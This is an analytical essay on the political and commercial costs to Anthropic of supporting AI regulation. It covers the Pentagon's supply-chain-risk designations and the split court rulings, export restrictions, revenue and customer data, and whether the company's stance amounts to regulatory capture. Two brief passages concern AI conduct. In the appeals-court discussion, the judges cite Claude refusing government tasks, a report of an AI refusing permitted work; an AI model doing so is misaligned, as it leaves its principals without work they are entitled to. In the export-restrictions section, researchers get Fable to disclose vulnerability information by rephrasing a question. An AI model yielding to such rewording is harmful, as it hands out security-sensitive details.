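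The government's lawyers argued that Amodei's speech did not cause officials to act, since he had advocated AI safety for years and they acted only after he refused the Pentagon's terms. The same argument applies equally to Anthropic's support for SB 53. The government had known about that support for more than five months, during which agencies kept using Claude and Michael kept negotiating.

Others who fought over the designation also treated contract terms as the issue. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) reports that in the summer Congress was considering a defence bill that would prohibit the Pentagon from designating an American company for declining contract terms. That wording suggests the drafters did not think lobbying was the real offence.

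### Two laws, two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and each designation went to a different court. A claim that "a court" upheld or struck down the designation therefore covers only one of the two cases.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Decision | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
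| Was it retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Position in early December 2026 | Blocked by a permanent injunction | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Section 3252 defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a sensitive military system, and it requires the Secretary to find that no less intrusive measure would be enough. Congress passed it in 2010 out of concern about attacks through a globalised technology industry. Lin held that Anthropic did not fit the definition, that Hegseth had skipped required steps, and that nothing in the law allowed him to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

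Anthropic challenged its designation under Section 4713 of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act directly in the appeals court, in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026). The Vanguard USA reports that the majority read the statute as covering a supplier that could "otherwise manipulate" its product, and interpreted that phrase to mean "arrange, operate, or control", which makes Anthropic's intentions irrelevant. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the judges thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply altered versions. The judges also cited cases in which Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic had since fixed the problem.

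Judge Gregory Katsas held in the majority opinion that weighing the risks of a new technology was the Secretary's responsibility, and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The different statutes explain why Anthropic could be a supply-chain risk under one law and not the other. They don't explain why the courts disagreed about retaliation, since both considered the same dispute. The legal test for retaliation resembles the attribution problem. A company must show that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's action, and the government can then defend itself by showing that it would have done the same without the speech.

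Lin thought Anthropic had passed the first step easily, because Michael's memo listed the company's hostility in the press as a reason to distrust it. She thought the government had failed at the second. The usage limits had been in place for two years without alarming anyone, and the threat to designate Anthropic came only after the quarrel became public. The appeals court rejected the retaliation claim. Even in April, when it refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case, the D.C. Circuit (2026) identified Anthropic's refusal as the impetus for the designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) excerpts the passage. Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, called the April order "a resounding victory for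 military readiness".

No court has found that officials retaliated against Anthropic for supporting an AI law. Lin, whose ruling is the most favourable to the company, found that officials punished it for criticising the Pentagon's view of how the military should use AI. She described Amodei's memo and its reference to regulation, but did not base her finding on it. A legislator's aide can fairly say that one federal judge found illegal retaliation for speech about AI safety, but should add that an appeals court disagreed.

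On 13 October, Anthropic petitioned for a rehearing by either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had extended a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to potentially every government contractor. CCIA, a technology trade association, made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The government opposed the petition on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

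Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a weak basis for a forecast, and news outlets had reported no decision by early December.

Even a complete victory would not give Anthropic its Pentagon business back. Lin's ruling left the department free to lawfully choose another supplier, as MeriTalk noted.

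### What happened to the $200 million agreement

It is unclear how the two-year agreement of July 2025, which had a $200 million ceiling, ended. *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, an article in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul that relies on Al Jazeera, reports that the designation led the Pentagon to cancel Anthropic's military contracts. But government lawyers told Lin during the summer that agencies had not yet terminated the company's federal contracts.

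The agreement had lost most of its purpose, whatever its legal status. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. By mid-June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models (Roytburg, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*). In November Michael told CNBC that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or for its supply chain (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*).

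The loss was certainly less than $200 million, because the agreement had already run for more than seven months. If the Pentagon had planned to spend the whole amount at an even pace, about $135 million would have remained in early March. If it kept paying through the 180-day removal period, about $90 million would have remained when that period ended. Both figures are too high if the Pentagon never intended to spend up to the ceiling.

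Michael's explanation in that interview differs from the court record. He said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, but Lin found that by then Anthropic was insisting on only two limits, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Michael may have been describing older terms or reading the second limit very broadly. Either way, he was still attributing the designation to restrictions on use nine months later, when no court case required him to comment, and he didn't mention legislation.

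### The June export restrictions

On Friday 12 June Anthropic announced that it was taking Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline because the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them. According to a Reuters report carried by Mint, Anthropic disabled the models for every customer to be sure of complying. The department later lifted the restrictions and Anthropic restored the models.

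The reported trigger was a security test. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, got Fable to reveal information about software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and Amazon told the White House, Roytburg reports. Anthropic called the flaw minor and said that rival models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could produce the same information without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter supporting Anthropic's view.

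If Anthropic was right about its rivals, the government treated it more harshly than it treated them, which might suggest a grudge. Hegseth still had one, and two days after the announcement he boasted that the Pentagon had "kicked Anthropic out of our building—forever". But the restrictions came from a different department, and officials had worried about the technology before June. In May, Michael told CNBC that Mythos's ability to find cyber vulnerabilities was "a separate national security moment".

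Officials may also have been quicker to believe that Anthropic's models were dangerous because Anthropic had said so for years. That would be a cost of issuing warnings rather than of backing a law, though a company can hardly campaign for AI laws without issuing warnings. No public evidence shows that the department considered either Anthropic's warnings or its support for legislation.

### Billions in court, less than 1% in the prospectus

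Anthropic told Lin that if the government's measures stood, its revenue from defence contractors and related clients would fall by 50 to 100 per cent, and its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". According to Mint, Reuters reported in early October that the company had told investors in its prospectus that contracts with government agencies brought in less than 1 per cent of annual revenue.

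These figures are compatible only if almost all of the forecast loss came from private customers. If "multiple billions" means at least $2 billion and government contracts are under 1% of revenue, annual revenue would have to exceed $200 billion for Anthropic to lose that much from government contracts alone. That is nearly thirty times the rate Amodei reported in October 2025. The forecast therefore depended mainly on Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban could have covered Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which work for the military and supply Anthropic with computing power.

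The ban had little time to do such damage, because Lin suspended it on 26 March, 27 days after the first posts, along with Trump's order and the section 3252 designation. In those weeks more than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic about the consequences of dealing with it, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic put no overall figure on its losses.

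Adevărul reports the billions as business that Anthropic says it has already lost, while stressing that this is the company's own estimate. In the court record, however, the number is a forecast of what would happen if the measures took full effect. Anthropic had an obvious reason to make the forecast large, since it needed to persuade Lin that it would suffer harm that money could not repair. The government answered that the company's revenue was growing. Lin gave that little weight because the growth came after she had blocked the measures, so the forecast was never tested.

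Anthropic gave its public account of its political troubles in its Form S-1, the registration statement a company files before it first sells shares to the public. It released the document on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the main passage, in which Anthropic warned that its stance on AI rules and safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Anthropic said it might face enforcement that comparable rivals would not, or worse treatment in government contracts and staff visas. It also said it expected to keep backing political groups and speaking out on AI policy.

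This is the closest the company has come to saying officially that supporting regulation hurts it. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because companies write risk factors to limit their liability. Investors may sue if a company conceals a danger that later lowers its share price, but they rarely sue over an unnecessary warning. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's risk factors ran to about 94 pages. SpaceX also warned investors that worse relations with the government could harm it, according to Mint. A company with only minor political friction might have published much the same warning as Anthropic.

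Anthropic's verbs help to separate what has happened from what might. It wrote that its positions "have attracted" criticism from influential politicians, but that the backlash and the disproportionate regulation "could" happen. It also described the February order, the designation and the June restrictions as government actions that might hurt its business. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company said it "may experience material revenue losses" from the February events. The published extracts don't attribute any of these actions to its support for a law.

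The 1% figure is more trustworthy than the forecast or the warnings because it describes the present, Anthropic can check it against its own accounts, and a false number in a prospectus would expose the company to lawsuits. It also shows why Anthropic could afford to lose federal customers. Many civilian agencies were paying almost nothing, since Anthropic had offered them Claude for $1 the previous August.

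The fall in Anthropic's share price was large, but it does not belong in the table. On 20 November, the day after the shares began trading, Michael repeated in an interview that the company was "definitely" a supply-chain risk. That morning the shares traded at about $87.63, nearly 10% below the previous day's close of $97.17, and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, complained about the interview's timing. But the price had already fallen from a first-day peak of $115.10 before Michael spoke. The fall also hurt shareholders more directly than the company, which had sold its new shares at $83.

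### Sorting the costs

| Group | Costs | Total, as far as the figures allow |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly for backing law | Sacks's attacks and the lost standing with officials | No known loss of money |
| Partly for backing law | 1789 Capital's refusal; Trump's post about Amodei | At least $100 million not invested, but replaced in full |
| Not shown to be for backing law | The presidential order, the contractor ban, both designations, the $200 million agreement and the export restrictions | At most $200 million from the agreement, one multi-million-dollar contract, and unmeasured lost sales |

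The October 2025 attacks belong in the first group because Sacks said he objected to state regulation and blamed Anthropic for it. Anthropic did lose standing, but agencies still bought Claude that winter, and the loss was not permanent. Amodei had what Anthropic called productive talks with senior White House officials in April, and dined with Trump in late September, according to Mint. Access to officials is valuable to a company that needs their permission for so much, but nobody has estimated the value of what Anthropic lost.

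Trump's September post is harder to classify. He called Amodei a "perfect little angel", evidently sarcastically, in what Stanciuc describes as an attack. That month Amodei had called on the AI industry to slow down and Trump was resisting demands for more regulation, so the post probably had something to do with Amodei's views on how to govern AI. But calling for companies to slow down is not the same as supporting a binding law, and the two men had plenty of other reasons to quarrel. The insult had no known financial effect, so moving it to another group would not change any total.

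The table leaves out the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry, which Anthropic also listed in its S-1. The inquiry covers the whole industry, so it can't be a penalty for something only Anthropic did.

Some readers will want to move the Pentagon's actions from the third group to the second because of Amodei's memo and Hegseth's remark about effective altruism. Using the invented percentages from the start of this section, suppose support for regulation accounted for a quarter of the Pentagon's decision. A quarter of the agreement's maximum value is $50 million, less than three days' sales at the October 2025 rate. A quarter of a forecast $2 billion loss is $500 million, but that loss would have occurred only if the contractor ban had stayed in force.

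Counting the Pentagon's actions as a cost of backing regulation would also do little to strengthen the evidence from SB 53, because when Anthropic endorsed the bill, no American company had reason to expect a label that the government had kept for firms with ties to foreign adversaries. Better evidence would be internal messages in which White House or Pentagon officials discussed state AI laws while deciding what to do about the contract. The record the government gave Lin, which she called "slim", consisted largely of papers from 2 and 3 March and documents prepared for the lawsuit, so the lack of such messages there does not prove that none exist.

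## Subtracting what the developer gained

A political attack can bring a developer customers, admirers and recruits as well as losses, and a loss it expected to earn back is weaker evidence of sincerity. Only sales the developer would not have made without the attack count as a gain from its stand. Anthropic's annual revenue rate rose almost tenfold in the year after Sacks accused it of regulatory capture, which makes its losses look trivial, but that growth might have happened anyway. If a company grows from $100 million to $150 million after an attack but would otherwise have reached $180 million, the attack cost it $30 million.

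### Revenue and valuation

| Period | Revenue | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $386 million | Full-year accounts |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | Full-year accounts |
| October 2025 | $7 billion a year | Rate given by Amodei |
| May 2026 | $47 billion a year | Rate from unnamed sources |
| August 2026 | $65 billion a year | Rate from unnamed sources |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year | Quarterly accounts |

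The full-year accounts appear in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) and the quarterly ones in its *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) cites Bloomberg for the May and August rates. US securities rules require an outside auditor to check the full-year accounts in a prospectus but not the quarterly ones, so the first two rows should be audited and the last probably isn't. Annual rates project recent sales over a whole year and are not audited.

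Investors valued Anthropic at $183 billion in September 2025 and, according to Kahn, at $965 billion in May 2026. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that it listed its shares on 19 November at a value of about $1.5 trillion. That figure seems to include shares that staff and others have a right to receive later. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) valued the company at the first day's closing price at $1.8 trillion with those shares and $1.3 trillion without them. Valuations aren't audited either, since they are only the prices investors agree to pay.

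### Business customers before and after the designation

The most detailed evidence comes from Ramp, which provides corporate cards and bill payment to American businesses. Its lead economist, Ara Kharazian, reports each month what share of those businesses pay each AI developer.

| Month | Paying Anthropic | Paying OpenAI | Political event |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 35.8% | Sacks attacks Anthropic |
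| December 2025 | 16.7% | 36.8% | |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 35.9% | |
| February 2026 | 24.4% | About 35% | Trump and Hegseth act on the 27th |
| March 2026 | 30.6% | 35.2% | A judge suspends the measures on the 26th |
| April 2026 | 34.4% | 32.3% | |
| October 2026 | 44.8% | 40.6% | |

These are the figures Ramp first published. Ramp later revised those for October 2025 to 16.6% for Anthropic and 40.6% for OpenAI, according to Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026), so the last row isn't strictly comparable with the others. The index also counts paying firms rather than their spending, and its sample is mostly American, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* (2026). OpenAI told Axios that its large customers don't pay by credit card (*Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*, 2026), although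 Ramp says it counts invoices too.

Sacks's attack brought no visible gain. The month after it, Anthropic's share rose by only 0.8 points, according to Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines*.

Anthropic grew much faster around the time of the Pentagon's action, but the acceleration had begun earlier. Its share rose by 2.8 points in January, 4.9 in February and 6.3 in March. In Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*, Kharazian linked the February rise partly to the backlash against OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon. OpenAI announced that deal late on 27 February, so the backlash can't explain purchases businesses made earlier in the month. Coverage of Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon might have influenced some of those purchases.

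March was the first full month after the designation. If Anthropic had repeated its February gain, its share would have been 1.4 points lower than it was. If the monthly gain had kept growing as it did between January and February, its share would have been 0.7 points higher. The data are therefore consistent with a small benefit, a small loss or no effect. Kharazian concluded in Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* that businesses had "shrugged it off", which means that the designation did little harm, not that it helped. Few of Ramp's customers are likely to be defence contractors, the firms with the most reason to worry.

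Kharazian had a better argument for thinking that reputation mattered. OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, was roughly as good as Anthropic's Claude Code and cheaper, yet Anthropic had more demand than it could serve. He suggested that Claude had become "cool" and that choosing it now reflected on the buyer. Engineers may also have preferred Claude Code for qualities that benchmarks don't measure. And if Anthropic was turning away business because it lacked computing power, attracting more customers could not have added much to its revenue that spring.

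By the autumn Kharazian was giving most of the credit to Claude Code and Claude Cowork, a tool for office tasks. In Ramp's *A few underrated trends in AI and software adoption*, his caveat was that Anthropic was popular as the Trump administration's "foil", and he left open how much a developer's perceived politics matter. Kharazian (2026) reported in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that the share of businesses paying Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI, rose by 2.2 percentage points to 6.3% in October 2026, while Anthropic's share rose by 1.1 points. Musk was Trump's largest donor, so SpaceXAI should have struggled if businesses chose their AI supplier by its politics. However, businesses might still reward a developer for opposing Trump without punishing one for supporting him.

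### Comparison with OpenAI

Demand for coding tools grew across the industry, so OpenAI's growth gives a rough idea of how Anthropic might have done without any special advantage. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Captures 73% of New Enterprise AI Spending, Overtaking OpenAI* (2026) put annualized revenue in March 2026 at about $25 billion for OpenAI and $19 billion for Anthropic. AI Productivity is an aggregator, so these figures are approximate. By October, OpenAI had reached $50 billion, according to a Reuters source quoted by The Paypers. If Anthropic had also doubled, it would have reached $38 billion instead of about $68 billion.

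The remaining $30 billion is the part that growth in the market doesn't explain. It is a ceiling on the benefit from politics, because it also includes every other advantage Anthropic had, such as better products or a head start among engineers. The prospectus attributes the company's growth to demand for Claude, adoption by businesses, and products such as Claude Code and Cowork, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). A company selling shares would rather credit its products than a quarrel with the president, but other evidence agrees with the prospectus:

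- About 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from metered use, according to Freedom Bunker. Among Ramp's customers, 1% of firms account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic, and engineering teams for 72% of the spending that Ramp can assign to a department.
- Financial Express reports that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier, while Anthropic's revenue over twelve months had grown about thirteenfold. If both figures cover the same customers and months, nearly 70% of that revenue came from customers who had chosen Anthropic before Sacks's October attack.

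Anthropic's lead also stopped growing while its political troubles continued. Freedom Bunker reports that spending on Anthropic's models through Ramp fell by 13% in September, when Trump mocked Amodei and the appeals court upheld one of the designations. OpenAI told investors that its growth had accelerated after it launched GPT-6 Astra that month. In the third quarter, Anthropic's growth slowed and it returned to an operating loss (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*).

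Constantin wrote in July that Anthropic's isolation and its commercial success were connected. They may be, but the success could have led to the isolation, because a company that sells so much to private customers can more easily risk a quarrel with the government. Ramp's analyses don't separate the effect of the attacks from the effect of the products. Separating them would require a comparison of similar businesses that differed in how much they cared about the dispute, or a survey, done at the time, asking buyers why they chose Claude.

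### Downloads, public opinion and staff

Consumers reacted more visibly than businesses. On 1 March Americans downloaded Claude 185,510 times, 69% more than the day before, while ChatGPT's downloads rose by 4%, according to Digiday's *How Anthropic's Pentagon refusal is paying off*. That weekend Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store. It had already risen from 131st on 30 January and spent most of February in the top 20, but the sudden jump is hard to explain without the dispute.

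Digiday suggested that the $200 million Anthropic gave up might prove the best marketing spend in Silicon Valley for years. If, to use invented assumptions, the extra 76,000 downloads a day had continued for a month and 5% of the new users had paid $20 a month for a year, Anthropic would have received about $27 million. The true increase in downloads was probably larger, because the 76,000 is measured against 28 February, when the clash had already affected downloads. But even three times that revenue would be slightly less than the $90 million that the Pentagon might still have paid under the agreement after the removal period.

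Digiday also reported scores from Pulsar, a firm that tracks how positively people talk about brands. Anthropic's rose from 61.2 to 63.9 out of 100 after the clash, while OpenAI's fell from 55.5 to 49.3. OpenAI's fall accounts for more than two-thirds of the widening gap, and signing the Pentagon deal might have caused that fall even if Anthropic had never spoken about AI laws. The scores are based on conversation, not on a survey of a representative sample of people.

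The evidence about staff is weaker still. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, roughly 170% more than a year earlier, according to Financial Express. It could evidently recruit during the dispute, but people had good reasons to join that had nothing to do with its politics. Its revenue grew much faster than its workforce, and The Paypers expected the listing to create thousands of paper millionaires among current and former employees. The headcount also doesn't show how many people left, or why.

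### Whether investors still saw a political risk

Anthropic's political troubles may still have cost its owners money, despite the strong share sale. After the June export restrictions, Roytburg asked whether the company's valuation reflected the government's willingness to switch off its main product overnight. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told her that he expected the company and the administration to make up and then clash again within weeks. He also thought foreign customers might turn to suppliers in their own countries. Kahn reported that the restrictions had partly prompted a British government review, under way by August, of the harm if it lost access to American models.

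If investors had marked Anthropic down by 5%, the loss at the time of listing would have been about $80 billion, far more than any measured cost of its disputes with the government. The seven founders together own about 10% of the company, so their share would have been about $8 billion. This would have been a serious personal cost, although only part of it would have come from supporting regulation.

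Anthropic's share price is only weak evidence of a political discount. Investors valued the company at about 26 times its annual revenue rate in autumn 2025 and about 22 times at its listing. OpenAI was seeking about 25 times, despite an operating loss last quarter of $13.5 billion, compared with Anthropic's $567 million. A political discount would explain the difference. But Freedom Bunker, citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI was struggling to find investors at that price, and a company's multiple often falls as its growth slows.

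The timing of investors' doubts also suggests that politics didn't cause them. In early October, days after the appeals court ruled against Anthropic, prospective buyers thought the company might be worth up to $2 trillion. According to The Paypers, they lowered their estimates after a company briefing on its finances, and again after technology shares fell sharply on 5 November. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies due to buy shares privately, WGCU reported. Hegseth's original ban could have covered Google and Microsoft, but they apparently thought that the ban was unlikely to return or that the shares were worth the risk.

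### Foreseeable gains and windfalls

A gain weakens the signal only if the developer expected it when it took its position. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it could expect some goodwill from customers and recruits who worried about AI, and a law that would require rivals to do safety work that Anthropic already did. It could hardly have expected the Pentagon to blacklist it five months later, or OpenAI to anger its users by taking a Pentagon contract the same evening.

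Even in February 2026 the gains were hard to foresee. The morning after the designation, Kahn (2026) wrote that it threatened "a serious blow" to Anthropic's business. Amodei may have expected some sympathy for refusing to help with mass surveillance, but probably not enough to outweigh the threatened ban on dealing with military contractors. The new customers that spring were therefore mostly unexpected, so they don't weaken the evidence from the refusal or from the endorsement of SB 53.

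Anthropic's later stands are weaker evidence of sincerity because the company now knows that a fight with the government can attract customers. In the earlier example, the sincere developer gained $70 million from backing a law and the insincere one $20 million, so a political cost of $40 million deterred only the insincere one. If both now expect the political attack to bring in $25 million in new sales, the net cost falls to $15 million and both back the law.

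The surge of enthusiasm damages Anthropic's credibility less than it might seem, for two reasons. People were reacting to a dispute about surveillance and weapons, and a developer could only guess whether a law on incident reports would get the same response. Sacks's earlier attack over state regulation also produced no such surge.

Anthropic also learned in 2026 how severe government penalties could be. Suppose a developer now believes that backing a law adds one percentage point to the chance of a government order that would cost it $5 billion. That adds $50 million to the expected cost, bringing it to $65 million after subtracting the new sales. The insincere developer therefore stays silent again.

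## Testing the regulatory capture explanation

The gains described in the last section came from people who admired Anthropic's stand. A developer can also gain from the law itself if the law hurts its competitors more than it hurts the developer. Sacks's accusation depends on this second kind of gain, so political costs alone can't refute it.

### How a regulated company can profit

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of regulatory capture, argues that industries usually seek regulation and shape it for their own benefit. A government can pay subsidies, keep out newcomers, suppress substitutes and fix prices, none of which companies can easily do for themselves. A few companies share the benefit, so they organise to get it, while each consumer loses too little to bother resisting. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which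 had not approved a new major airline since its creation in 1938. He also studied American states' truck weight limits in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be looser where farmers owned more trucks, and where railways competed less with trucks because they carried freight over long distances.

*Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by Steven Salop and David Scheffman, explains how a company can profit from a rule that costs it money, even if no rival goes out of business. If the rule raises its competitors' costs, they charge more, and the market price goes up. The company gains as long as the price rises by more than its own cost per unit does. Suppose a large company makes a product for $8, its smaller rivals make it for $10, and the market price is $10. A rule then adds $1 to the rivals' costs and 20 cents to the large company's. If the price rises to $11 and the large company sells as much as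 before, its profit per unit goes from $2 to $2.80.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how such rules win public support. Baptists in the American South had moral reasons for backing laws that closed liquor stores on Sundays, and bootleggers benefited because they could sell illegal alcohol without competition. Politicians could please both groups while publicly citing only the Baptists' reasons. The two groups never had to meet, and the bootleggers' profits didn't make the Baptists insincere or the law bad.

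Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), an opinion article critical of Anthropic, says that the people who own the company also fund the movement demanding that it be regulated. Two of Anthropic's early investors, Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, do fund work on AI safety. But a rich person who thinks AI is dangerous might well invest in the developer that seems most careful and also give money to its critics, so one would expect this overlap whether or not there is a scheme.

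### Companies that backed rules on themselves

Other industries show that a company can sincerely want a costly law for selfish reasons. Amanda Kennard's *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020) argues that some companies support climate regulation that costs them money because it costs their competitors more. For example, a power company that burns gas can gain from a carbon tax because a rival that burns coal emits roughly twice as much for the same electricity. An observer who saw only the gas company's tax bill might mistake its support for altruism.

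Philip Morris is harder to interpret. From about 2000 the company, which sold around half the cigarettes Americans bought, supported the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulating tobacco, while its main competitors opposed it. Critics called the resulting bill, which Congress passed in 2009, the "Marlboro Monopoly Act", because limits on advertising make it harder to challenge the leading brand.

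Patricia McDaniel and Ruth Malone studied the company's reasons in *Understanding Philip Morris's Pursuit of US Government Regulation of Tobacco* (2005), using internal documents made public through lawsuits. They found that Philip Morris wanted to improve its position in court and repair an image that was hurting its share price, political influence and employee morale. These motives mostly concern the company's brand, though it may also have wanted a protected market, as critics claimed. Philip Morris kept up its support for most of a decade, so persistence doesn't rule out self-interest. The law also gave the FDA real powers over cigarettes, so the company's self-interest didn't make the law worthless.

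*What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, a Malone News newsletter that regards AI regulation as capture, cites the economist Patrick Newman for an older example. Large Chicago meatpackers had supported federal inspection since 1891, because it got American meat back into European markets that had restricted it over sanitary concerns. In 1906 Senator Albert Beveridge wanted the packers to pay for the inspectors, but they persuaded Congress to keep paying from the Treasury. Newman thinks they also gained from having the requirements extended to smaller competitors.

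The newsletter is a partisan source for this history, but the story suggests checking whether inspection of AI would reassure buyers and who would pay for it. Reassuring buyers helps an honest seller without hurting anyone else, so a commercial motive isn't always capture. But a company that wants inspection for its own benefit will prefer someone else to pay. The federal framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would require large developers to engage independent evaluators. It doesn't settle who would pay them, though Anthropic suggests that government money or a common industry fund could.

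### Baker, Sacks and Amodei in August 2026

The capture accusation returned in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker appeared on All-In, Sacks's podcast. Baker said that "multiple people I trust" had told him Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic's communications chief called the claim "complete and utter nonsense", while Sacks pointed out that Amodei had not directly addressed it, as Kahn reported. The claim is hearsay, and even if Amodei said it, a prediction that AI will concentrate the economy is not evidence about which laws he wants.

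Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an oversight body for AI like FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. Amodei supported the idea. Sacks, whom Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes at length, called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans wait for driving licences. He predicted that models would queue for testing and approval, that American developers would lose to China as a result, and that the arrangement would become "pure regulatory capture".

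The full capture argument combines Sacks's complaint with those of other critics. Audits, like compliance with a patchwork of state laws, burden small companies most. Townhall contrasts audits with legal liability, which grows with the harm a product does and would therefore cost Anthropic more. A queue delays a newcomer with nothing else to sell, while an established developer keeps selling the models it has already released. Fear of misuse also leads to restrictions on open-weight models, which Townhall says are only about four months behind the best closed ones.

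Amodei replied on X that Silicon Valley libertarians see all regulation as capture, while many other people see it as a check on corporate power. He said both views are too simple because the effect depends on the rules. He said Anthropic tried hard to propose rules that "disadvantage (slow down) frontier AI companies while *advantaging* smaller competitors", and pointed to the proposed exemptions for companies with low revenue or low training costs. The Tribune's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei rejects claim AI regulation would concentrate power* reports that he also said lighter testing for less advanced models could help challengers, including developers of open-weight models.

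Kahn took Amodei's side. He repeated a quip by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a San Francisco sandwich shop has to comply with more regulation than OpenAI or Anthropic, and noted that the city still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison shows that regulation and competition can coexist. But there are so few frontier AI developers that losing one possible entrant to regulation would matter a great deal, while losing 30 possible restaurants would hardly affect the city.

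### Who the thresholds cover

Amodei's claim about smaller competitors is easy to check against the coverage rules in the laws and proposals. PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* gives the cutoffs in Anthropic's first federal proposal, from July 2025.

| Law or proposal | Developers with full duties | Smaller developers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's proposal, July 2025 | Annual revenue of about $100 million, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending | Exempt |
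| SB 53, September 2025 | Models above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Short reports and incident reporting for models above 10²⁶ operations |
| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Models above 10²⁵ operations, and either AI revenue above $500 million or more than $1 billion a year in AI research and development | Exempt |

Anthropic raised the revenue cutoff fivefold between its two federal proposals, which exempts more startups. The June framework also omits the light duties that SB 53 places on small developers. It covers models trained with a tenth of the computation, but only if the developer is already large. Ordinary startups, the companies Sacks said he was protecting, would have no obligations under it.

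A startup that wants to compete with Anthropic at the frontier would probably have to spend more than $1 billion a year on research, so the framework would cover it before it had sold anything. Suppose that independent evaluation costs $5 million a year, an invented figure. That is 1% of revenue for a developer with $500 million in sales and less than 0.01% for Anthropic at its latest revenue rate. Critics are therefore right that the burden is uneven among the companies covered. But the burden is small, because a developer spending $1 billion on research would spend only 0.5% as much on evaluation. That does not support the prediction in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* that regulation will strangle new companies in the cradle.

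Anthropic endorsed SB 53 only after the legislature had raised the bill's revenue threshold from $100 million. This is weak evidence against regulatory capture, because a company that wanted to burden startups should have preferred the lower threshold. Anthropic gained nothing directly from the increase. Its 2024 revenue was below the new threshold, but the act took effect in 2026 and applies based on the previous year's revenue, which for Anthropic was far above it.

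However, the same amendments lowered the penalties and removed the audits, which made the law cheaper for Anthropic too. Its endorsement could therefore mean that it was willing to spare startups, or only that it welcomed the lower cost to itself.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents of the bill, and three other business associations as opposed unless it was amended, though some may not have had time to react to the latest changes. If SB 53 protected large technology companies as a group, their associations would have had reason to support it. Anthropic might still have gained at the expense of its large rivals. But according to one of the act's findings, in the text held by AGORA, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily,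 so the law can't have raised their costs by much. Startup investors do have some reason to worry, because another finding is that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that the state may then need more legislation.

### Queues, waiting periods and evaluators

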